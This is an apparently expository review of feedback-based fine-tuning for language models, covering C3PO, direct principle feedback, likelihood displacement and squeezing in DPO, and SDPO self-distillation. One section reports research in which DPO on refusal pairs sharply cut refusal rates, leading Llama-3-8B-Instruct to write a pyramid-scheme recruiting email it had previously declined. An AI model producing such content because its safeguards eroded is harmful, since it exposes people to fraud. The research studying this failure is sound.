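Prompting had the highest adherence, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied reduced both adherence and these unwanted changes, so the overall score hardly changed. Context distillation here means fine-tuning on C3PO's revised answers. The version with negatives also trains on the model's original answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, which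 halved the unwanted changes but also lowered adherence.

C3PO adhered to the feedback somewhat less than prompting did, but it removed most of the change in answers the feedback didn't apply to. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in overgeneralisation as 30%, but the drop from 0.503 to 0.150 is 35 points, or 70%. C3PO scores higher than prompting when adherence and preserving other answers are weighted equally, and adherence would have to count about three times as much for prompting to come out ahead.

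Plain DPO scored about 0.40 overall, which is worse than the 0.5 for an unchanged model. That 0.5 is slightly too high, because a model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same prompt. If it explains its code half the time, two answers will often differ by chance, and the absolute value counts every such difference as change. But even if all of the 0.133 change measured for the most conservative method were due to chance, an unchanged model would still score about 0.43, above plain DPO.

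It is less clear why plain DPO also had the lowest adherence. C3PO used the same pairs and reached 0.563, so adding fine-tuning on old answers to other prompts made the model better at following the feedback. One possible explanation is that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer too, if that of the rejected answer falls further, and that the fine-tuning terms limit this effect.

### Combining feedback and tightening the constraint

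All these runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Stephan and colleagues tested whether they could combine two pieces of feedback by adding together the additional weights from separate runs. In ten such pairs, adherence barely fell and the change elsewhere stayed the same. A user could then add or drop a preference without retraining, which would avoid the ever-longer prompts that motivated the work. But it is unclear whether this would still work with twenty preferences, some of them contradictory.

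The researchers also tried a stricter way to preserve old behaviour. Instead of fine-tuning on old answers, they minimised the KL divergence between the old and new models' token probabilities along those answers. This substantially reduced adherence to the feedback, and they suggest that small changes on unrelated prompts may be useful. The result is a little surprising because, as with context distillation, the two losses have the same gradient when averaged over many samples. But the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt, with settings that favoured likely tokens, so fine-tuning constrained the other tokens less. A smaller weight on the stricter loss might also have given a different result.

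### Direct principle feedback

At about the same time, Castricato, Lile and colleagues independently made preference pairs from answers and their revisions (*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, 2024). Their method, direct principle feedback, shortens constitutional AI by training on these pairs directly with DPO, without the usual step of ranking several answers.

The researchers applied the method to instructions not to mention something, such as telling a chatbot that advises students on British universities to avoid American ones. Telling a model to avoid a topic puts the topic in its prompt, which can make the model more likely to mention it. The researchers had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas. StableBeluga2, an open model with 70 billion weights, then wrote conversations in which the chatbot mentions the forbidden rival. The same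 model criticised the chatbot's last turn and rewrote it. After discarding revisions that still mentioned the rival, the researchers had 162,000 conversations.

Castricato and colleagues trained two versions of the open chat model OpenHermes. They set β to 0.5, a fairly high value, to keep the models close to the originals. They then tested the models on rivals that had not appeared in training. The table gives the share of answers that mention the forbidden topic.

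| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The column without an instruction tests for overgeneralisation, and the trained model passes. The problem is easier than the one C3PO addresses, because the rule stays in the prompt. The model learns to obey any instruction of this kind and doesn't have to remember one particular rule or work out when it applies. A developer can change the forbidden topic without further training, but has to include the instruction in every conversation.

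### Changes the scores don't cover

When Stephan and colleagues check for change elsewhere, they measure only the behavior that the feedback addresses, which they argue is the most likely to change. Their test would therefore miss new code errors or a ruder tone after training on the Python feedback. Castricato and colleagues also ran general benchmarks before and after training, and the 13B model showed no large loss of ability on them. Its average on four knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 61.4 to 61.8, while its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 6.28 to 6.09.

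DPO can also change traits that such benchmarks don't test. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), standard DPO on a broad preference dataset made Llama 3.1 8B more prone to all four undesired behaviors tracked, including making up sensitive resources. For another behavior, removing matching examples from the data did not fully stop the increase. That dataset covers far more than one sentence of feedback, so the result doesn't show that C3PO has similar effects, but C3PO's benchmark scores would not reveal them if it did.

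The scores are also a weak measure of the quality of the answers. One piece of feedback is to use a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic. C3PO's sample brochure has the right format, but its first answer ends with "These programs include:" and no list follows. A judge that scores only how well an answer implements the feedback could still give it full marks.

The test prompts also came from the same generator and categories as the training prompts. C3PO was trained on hundreds of examples of what GPT-4 treated as in or out of scope, whereas the prompted model was given none. The results therefore don't show how C3PO handles an unfamiliar kind of near-scope request, or a user who would set the boundary differently from GPT-4.

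### Prompting on newer models

Mistral-7B and GPT-4 are now old, and nobody appears to have published a replication or direct successor of C3PO on models from 2025 or 2026. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes synthetic preference pairs with a constraint on unrelated contexts as existing work, but the recent studies it cites use reinforcement learning that combines critiques with scores.

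*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the prompting half of the comparison on newer models. It gave ten models a user's stored preferences, such as a humorous tone or emojis, and asked them for formal messages, for example to a tax official. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, a slightly later version of the model in the C3PO experiments, applied 50% of the preferences that suited the message and 38% of those that didn't. The rates were 87% and 41% for GPT-5.2, and 89% and 86% for Gemini 3 Pro. Turning on reasoning in two other models raised both rates.

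An explicit instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences cut the share of them that Gemini 3 Pro applied from 86% to 13%, and the share that GPT-5.2 applied from 41% to 22%. The share of suitable preferences applied fell by less than four percentage points. Mistral-7B had a similar instruction in the C3PO experiments and still overgeneralised badly. The two sets of experiments used different measures, but C3PO's advantage over prompting would probably be smaller on a current model, at least when the boundary is as clear as the one between a chat and a letter to the tax office.

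Models do much worse when the situation determines whether a preference applies. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) kept the preference and the request the same and changed only the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. GPT-6 Astra applied the preference in both answers in 71% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 89%. A stricter prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's figure to 54%. Some of the intended answers are debatable, though. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and buying coffee elsewhere later. This counted as a failure, but a person with that taste might well agree with the advice.

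Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, offer a possible explanation for this behavior. On the BenchPreS data, Google's Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when its only task was to judge whether they applied. When it wrote the message, a grader gave it 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly those preferences showed. When it had to state its judgment before writing, that score fell to 1.8, but the score for suitable preferences also fell, from 8.2 to 6.8. Stephan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they asked for reasoning first.

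Jang and colleagues found that a model is more inclined to apply a preference when the prompt mentions that an answer will be required. The model still distinguishes suitable from unsuitable preferences about as well as before, but its threshold for applying them is lower. Subtracting a fixed number from the model's score for "apply" removed much of the unwanted use and kept most of the wanted use. If this holds more widely, C3PO's almost 2,000 examples of unchanged behavior may work partly by raising that threshold.

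## When preference training lowers the likelihood of the preferred answer

Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both answers become less likely. In the email example, suppose longer training lowers the log-probability of the chosen email from −20 to −22 and that of the rejected email from −18 to −28. The margin is then 0.1 · (10 − 2) = 0.8, and the loss is about 0.37, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss has improved, but the model is now about seven times less likely to write the email the user wanted.

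Since probabilities add up to one, some other response has become more likely. The loss has no term for that response, so it may be another email without emojis, which would suit the user just as well, but it could also be an email full of exclamation marks or a refusal to write to the boss at all.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred answer, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

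### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues first studied the smallest possible case, in which a model read a statement and answered with a single token whether it would say such a thing. They trained the model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers, such as "No" preferred over "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at one stage of training. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

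The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a vector, and each token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector w. Training on one pair moves the text vector towards w₊ − w₋, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. The score of any token z therefore changes in proportion to

```
w_z · ( w₊ − w₋ )
```

Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how strongly it disagrees, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so a step of size one adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". Starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 become 0.51, 0.41 and 0.08. "No" is now more than five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, but "Yes" is more likely than either.

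The shift to "Yes" did not last in OLMo-1B. By step 100, most of the probability had moved to versions of "no" with a space in front, which mean the same as the chosen token.

### Which pairs cause it

For longer answers, let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step on one pair moves the weights along g₊ − g₋, which changes the log-probability of the chosen answer in proportion to

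```
g₊ · ( g₊ − g₋ ) = ‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋
```

The chosen answer loses probability when g₊ · g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖², where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers. Similarity is not enough, because training on two identical answers would leave the probability unchanged. The rejected answer's gradient must also be larger than the chosen answer's.

Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form that is cheaper to compute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

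```
CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²
```

Here S₊ is the sum of the vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and S₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The paper tested the score by training separately on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, at five levels of CHES. Training raised the probability of the chosen answers on low-scoring subsets, but lowered it increasingly as the score rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

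Length matters too. The text vectors of different answers mostly point in similar directions, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score.

### Training to refuse that made models comply

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two open chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts. A judge model identified refusals, which were preferred over other answers, and a reward model broke ties. Ties were common because the models already refused most of the requests, and for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

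After one pass of DPO over these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. In one case, Llama had twice declined, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training with one refusal as the chosen answer and the other as the rejected answer, it wrote the email.

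The researchers used the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss, 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments, which probably made the effect larger. They note that DPO has often worked well for general instruction following, so displacement may often be benign there.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines training that pushes down an already unlikely answer. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and all the others often lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

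The table shows one such step, with a step size of one, for the sign-off of an email. It leaves out the part of the update that raises the likelihood of a chosen answer.

| Next token | Before | After lowering the emoji | After lowering "Best" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| "Regards" | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| "Cheers" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Emoji | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Lowering the emoji's probability could free only 0.01, but "Best" gained 0.09, nearly all of it from two sign-offs that nobody had criticised. Lowering "Best", which was likely to begin with, raises the probability of all the alternatives. This difference is one argument for on-policy training, since answers that the model has just written are rarely as unlikely as the emoji.

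In a real pair, the upward push on the preferred answer partly offsets this. Where the two answers first differ, the preceding text is the same, so the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token except the chosen and rejected ones. After that point, the preceding text differs between the answers, and the pushes no longer cancel exactly.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the likelihood of many kinds of answers while training models of up to 2.8 billion weights on preference pairs from existing datasets. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest that this shift may explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference training.

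Their remedy was to fine-tune a model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model did slightly worse than one with the usual fine-tuning, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

### Are small revisions at risk?

A revision made in response to a critique usually keeps most of the original answer, so training on the two as a preference pair seems likely to cause displacement, a drop in the probability of the preferred answer. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The report's reason for using it is that plain DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability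 when the two answers barely differ. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists three earlier papers that attribute displacement to similarity between the two answers, but notes that they measured similarity in different ways.

Edit distance did not predict displacement, which counts against this view, although a general dataset like UltraFeedback may contain few pairs as close as a draft and its light revision. The gradient formula suggests that the kind of revision matters. Changing one word gives two nearly equal gradients, so the pair should have little effect in either direction. Cutting text is riskier because it makes the rejected answer the longer one. In C3PO's coding example, for instance, the revision drops the explanation and keeps the code. A revision that adds a missing step should be safer.

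Some researchers deliberately make the two answers in a pair similar. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a stronger model creates the chosen answer by improving the rejected one with as few changes as possible, so that the two differ in little besides quality. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and that greater contrast within a pair helps mainly because the chosen answer then tends to be better. For pairs made from critiques, the quality of the revision may therefore matter more than how much it differs from the original.

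Training on one pair can also affect the likelihood of answers in other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that a single training step on one pair made the chosen answer more likely, but a step on a whole batch made many chosen answers less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers in different pairs. Datasets built from one piece of feedback may be especially prone to this, because the chosen email in one pair can resemble the rejected email in another.

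### Filtering pairs and supporting the chosen answer

Razin and colleagues compared two remedies in the refusal experiment. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which left fewer than twenty pairs. The second kept all the pairs and added a fine-tuning term, −log π(y⁺ | x), to the loss. The middle columns show the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers.

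| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59 | −48 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | +20 | +29 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −46 | −28 | Higher than with the fine-tuning term |

Filtering gave the highest refusal rates even though the chosen answers lost a lot of probability. That probability must have gone mostly to other refusals. A drop in the chosen answer's probability is therefore a warning sign, but does not by itself mean that the model has got worse.

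Preference training can reduce accuracy on other tasks even when the preferred answers stay about as likely as before. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 549 preference pairs about company filings. The loss combined DPO, averaged per token, with a fine-tuning term on the preferred answer. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, apparently because of this term, and over 96% of the margin came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. The model was also tested on two tasks that the pairs didn't cover. Its accuracy fell by 30 points on sorting questions into five categories but barely changed on extracting details from filings.

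Yuan suspects that format played a part. Most of the chosen answers were about 200 words long, while the sorting task requires only a label. The experiment didn't include a run without the fine-tuning term, so it can't show which part of the loss caused the damage.

### Letting the model write the chosen answer

Razin and colleagues generated their refusal pairs with the model they were training, so on-policy answers alone do not prevent displacement. On-policy answers can help with a different problem, where the chosen answer is unlike anything the model would write.

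*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the video platform Bilibili trained its small chat model, Index-1.9B-Chat, to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers compared two sources of chosen answers: refusals written by people and refusals the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. The rejected answer was the model's ordinary response.

The model assigned very low probability to the human-written refusals. Training on them made it refuse too often and caused severe forgetting. Training on the self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects, and Li and colleagues used them for the released model. They describe these results without giving refusal rates or test scores.

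Their example suggests another possible cause. When asked how to make a computer virus, the model wrote a refusal that mentions computer viruses. The human-written refusal states only that the model cannot answer this question for now, so it would fit any request. Training on many such generic refusals could teach a model to give them in response to any request, whether a person or a model wrote them.

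When Razin and colleagues used refusals from other models as the preferred answers and compliant answers as the rejected ones, the preferred refusals became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop. But they measured refusals only on unsafe requests, so they wouldn't have seen the excess refusals that Li and colleagues describe.

### Newer versions of the loss

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty behind DPO. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises changes from the original model only on answers in the dataset. Under mild assumptions, the best policy for that objective gives each of these answers at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability.

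SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, divides β by π/π_ref separately for each answer. Suppose the chosen answer keeps its probability and the log-probability of the rejected one drops by 3. With β = 0.1, the margin in DPO is 0.3. In SquaredPO it is 0.1 · 3 · e³, about 6, so the loss is almost zero and training nearly stops lowering the rejected answer's probability.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and compared it with the starting model. With DPO, the trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, but only 34.7% after four. With SquaredPO, it won 50.8% after one pass and 51.0% after four. SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model, perhaps because the researchers used settings that are standard for DPO. Chosen answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Of the chosen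 answers whose likelihood fell in the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

Other recent proposals address the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that making a very unlikely answer even less likely teaches the model little and can shift probability to the wrong outputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimisation method but not the loss.

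It is unclear how much such changes improve the final model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights. None was significantly better than plain DPO, though the best scored 53.9% against plain DPO's 49.8%. The study used five runs per variant and a strict threshold to allow for the many comparisons, so it could have missed a real gain of a few points. It also compared accuracy, which would not reveal a drop in refusals like the one Razin and colleagues found.

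## Using the model with feedback in view as its own teacher

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, trains a model using only its own answer and some feedback on it, such as an error message or a sentence from a user. It doesn't need a second answer for comparison, as preference training does. SDPO turns the feedback into a separate training signal for every token.

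### Re-scoring the answer

In one example, the prompt is a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so deleting `+ 1` excludes n.

The training program puts the feedback into the prompt, along with an instruction to solve the original question correctly. It then runs the same model over the old answer. The model writes nothing new in this pass. It only computes, at each position, how probable every next token would be now that the feedback is in view. In this role the model is called the self-teacher, and the model without the feedback is the student. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's:

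```
loss = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, f, y_<t) )
```

Here f is the feedback and π_T is the self-teacher. The gradient flows only through the student's side of the comparison, because otherwise the loss could also fall if the self-teacher learned to ignore the feedback.

This method is context distillation in which the added text differs for each answer and the student writes the answers itself. The extra pass takes little time because the model can process all positions of an existing answer at once, but must write a new answer one token at a time.

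The self-teacher's prompt can also contain a correct solution. If the model attempts a problem eight times and one program passes the tests, that program goes into the prompt when the self-teacher re-scores all eight attempts, including the successful one.

### One advantage per token

The gradient of this loss has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with a separate advantage for each possible token v at each position t:

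```
A_t(v) = log( π_T(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) )
```

The following probabilities are invented, but they show how this works for the function above.

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+" after "n" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| ")" in the same place | 0.45 | 0.90 | +0.69 |
| "range" earlier in the line | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

Training lowers the probability of "+" a lot and barely changes the probability of "range". In the real example, too, the probabilities changed noticeably at only a few tokens, around the end of the range.

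GRPO would give every token in the function the same advantage, including "range" and the function's name. It computes no advantage for ")", because the model did not write that token, while SDPO computes one for each of the most likely alternatives. SDPO can still use the feedback when every attempt at a problem fails.

The advantages over the tokens of an answer sum to log(π_T(y) / π(y)). This is the same log-ratio as the reward implied by C3PO's preference pairs, with the self-teacher in place of the revising model. As with C3PO, if the model misreads the feedback, the student learns the misreading.

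### Keeping the teacher stable

The student and the self-teacher share their weights, so each training step also moves the target. Suppose a phrase starts at even odds and the feedback always triples its odds. A self-teacher frozen at the start puts the odds at 3 to 1, and the student stops there. If the self-teacher is always the current model, its odds are 9 to 1 by the time the student reaches 3 to 1, and 27 to 1 by the time the student reaches 9 to 1. The odds keep rising for as long as training on the same feedback continues.

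Hübotter and colleagues tried two ways to slow the self-teacher down. One is to give it an average of past weights:

```
θ_T ← (1 − α) · θ_T + α · θ
```

where θ are the student's weights and α is 0.01. The other, a trust region, mixes the initial and current self-teachers' log-probabilities:

```
log π_T = (1 − α) · log π_T,initial + α · log π_T,current + constant
```

With α = 0.01, the odds in the example would settle at about 3.03 to 1 under the trust region. Under averaging they would still drift, but much more slowly.

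With an unregularised self-teacher, the model reached at most 36.1% accuracy on a programming test before training diverged. Accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, 49.3% with an averaged one and 50.6% with the trust region. Some constraint on the teacher is clearly necessary. The evidence for letting the teacher learn at all is weaker, since the gains over the frozen teacher are 0.5 and 1.8 points and the standard errors run up to 0.9.

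### Results on programming problems

The programming test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems from early 2025. When a program failed, the feedback included an error such as "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training. After 80 steps it solved 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, a gap of about ten problems. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers as GRPO.

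Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the same 131 problems were used for both training and evaluation. Only half of the test cases were visible during training, so a program could not pass just by fitting those. But the result shows how fast a model learns a fixed set of problems, and gives little evidence about new ones. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is fair.

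Hübotter and colleagues used separate test questions for science and tool use, where SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In these experiments, they gave the self-teacher no written feedback, only a successful attempt at the same question.

The benefit of SDPO depends on the size of the model. With Qwen3-0.6B, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the programming problems, and the gap was wider for larger models. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This would make sense if small models can't use feedback in their prompts well, since the advantages they compute would then be mostly noise. Mixing the two kinds of advantage, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, helped the 0.6B model but slightly hurt the 8B one.

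### Rich feedback or dense credit?

SDPO uses more information than GRPO and spreads it over individual tokens. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token received the same number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO. Using an advantage for only the most likely token at each position did better, and using advantages for the 100 most likely tokens did best. Both differences therefore seem to help.

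But the "rich feedback" in this comparison includes the model's own correct solutions as well as error messages. Another experiment varied what the self-teacher saw. The last column shows accuracy within 60 steps of training.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the failed program | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
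| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The program's output alone gave 39.9%, about what GRPO achieved in 80 steps without that output. The large gain came from combining the output with a correct solution, and finding a correct solution requires only the pass-or-fail result that GRPO also has. So SDPO's lead over GRPO on these problems doesn't come from error messages alone.

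Adding the failed attempt to the prompt made things worse. The self-teacher's new program then produced the same output as the old one 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out. The trained student's outputs also became less varied.

Error messages matter more on problems the model has never solved, because no correct solution is available. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on nine very hard problems, one at a time, using the feedback from each batch of attempts. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the untrained model succeeded in 41.5%, and a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%.

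At the start, the self-teacher almost never wrote a correct program for these nine problems and ten slightly easier ones, and for 15 of the 19 it never did. A model can apparently identify which tokens to change before it can solve the problem. However, the paper's claim of three times fewer attempts holds at one particular success rate. The first solution to a very hard problem took an average of 1,739 attempts with SDPO and 2,180 with repeated sampling, counting a failure to find one as 2,750 attempts. SDPO was slower on eight of the 19 problems.

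### Effects on other abilities

To check for forgetting, Hübotter and colleagues gave the models trained on programming four other tests. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning. The other two are the difficult requests and the creative writing tasks from ArenaHard, where a language model judges the answers. They also tested a version of fine-tuning on revised answers, in which the student learned to copy the self-teacher's successful programs.

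| | Before training | SDPO | GRPO | Fine-tuning on self-teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 27.9 | 48.8 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| Difficult requests | 14.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Average without programming | 43.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

SDPO learned the most about programming and lost the least elsewhere. The researchers conclude that on-policy methods do not suffer from catastrophic forgetting.

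That conclusion is true of the averages, but IFEval and MMLU-Pro hardly moved, and they dominate the average because their scores are high. Creative writing fell by almost a fifth under SDPO, from 13.7 to 11.1, after training that had nothing to do with writing. The score on difficult requests fell by an eighth. SDPO and GRPO differ by only 0.3 points on each of these two tests, and the table gives no margins of error, so SDPO may have no real advantage there.

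None of the four tests measures overgeneralisation. After training on "Don't include n", the model might leave out n even when a user asks for the numbers up to and including n. Only near-scope prompts like those in the C3PO experiments would reveal this. Nothing in SDPO's loss preserves the model's behaviour on such prompts. The self-teacher indicates which tokens should change in one answer, but not which other requests the change should apply to.

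This is probably a small problem for error messages, because a program that divides by zero is wrong no matter who asked for it. It matters more for feedback about taste. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO works for open-ended writing.

### Shorter reasoning and lost accuracy

Another side effect of SDPO was shorter answers, although none of the feedback included a request for them. Its answers to the science and tool-use questions were less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues see as an improvement. In one chemistry answer, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated a calculation four times and chose the wrong option after 5,549 tokens. The model trained with SDPO chose the right option after 764 tokens.

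Kim and colleagues found that the same change can severely reduce accuracy in mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, on about 14,000 varied problems. The self-teacher saw a full correct solution. Accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME24, a set of 30 hard contest questions, and by about 15% on the easier AMC23. GRPO raised both scores slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% and from 89.3% to 91.1%. With SDPO, accuracy on AIME24 also fell by about 12% for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length, and by 46% for Qwen3-1.7B.

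The proposed explanation follows from the formula for the advantage. Writing "Wait" and checking a step is useful when a model works alone, but there is little to check when the solution is in its prompt. On 100 problems, the DeepSeek model used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" 182 times per answer when it worked alone, and 9 times with the full solution in view. These words therefore tend to have negative advantages even where a check was needed. The divergence between student and self-teacher was about twice the average at "Wait" and up to seven times the average at "Hmm". The student learns to write as if it had the solution, which it won't have when someone uses it.

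For example, one AIME24 problem is to count the ways to fill a small grid with digits so that two sums have the required values. The model trained with SDPO used only one of the two conditions, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1000. The model trained with GRPO kept checking, found that the other condition ruled out most of these grids, and gave the correct answer of 45.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 correct answers it had written without seeing the solution, and its AIME24 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, the score fell to 20.2%. Training on correct answers can therefore do harm, although the answers in the second set were also much shorter, so they lacked more than expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues also penalised ten words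 that express doubt during GRPO. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, but by less than with SDPO. Losing these words seems to be one cause of the damage, though perhaps not the only one.

The results in chemistry and programming look less contradictory given how varied the training problems were. The chemistry questions come in only six types, and the programming test reused its 131 problems. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO learned them quickly and with much shorter answers. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. SDPO harmed performance on unseen contest questions more when it was trained on fewer problems. Apparently, a model trained on a narrow range of problems can solve them without expressing doubt, but this works less well on other kinds of problems.

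They also found that an averaged teacher, with α = 0.05, did more damage than a frozen one. As in the example of the tripling odds, a more confident student makes the next teacher more confident too. Asking the self-teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little.

### Does the damage extend to critiques?

A full solution contains much more information than a critique such as "Don't include n." When Kim and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the solution and left only the final write-up, the self-teacher's responses contained nearly as much doubt as those of a model working without the solution, and training did less harm. A critique that points to one mistake might do even less harm, but they did not test critiques.

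Other researchers have had mixed results with SDPO in mathematics. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems. SDPO did not collapse, and it raised the model's average over eight mathematics, science and general reasoning tests from 30.2% to 38.8%, but GRPO, a simpler method, raised it to 39.6%. Their own method reached 46.3%. It uses written feedback to get new attempts at problems where every attempt has failed, and trains only once a checker confirms that some of the new attempts are correct.

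In contrast, *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO drove the training score of Qwen3-8B-Base to zero within 20 steps. The answers became longer in that run, so brevity doesn't easily explain the drop.

*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) describes a similar pattern over longer runs. SDPO learns faster at first, but GRPO overtakes it and SDPO often collapses. The paper traces part of the problem to answers that are already correct. Although these need no correction, the self-teacher still assigns their tokens different probabilities than the student does, and the student learns from the differences. The paper proposes using GRPO for correct answers and SDPO for failed ones.

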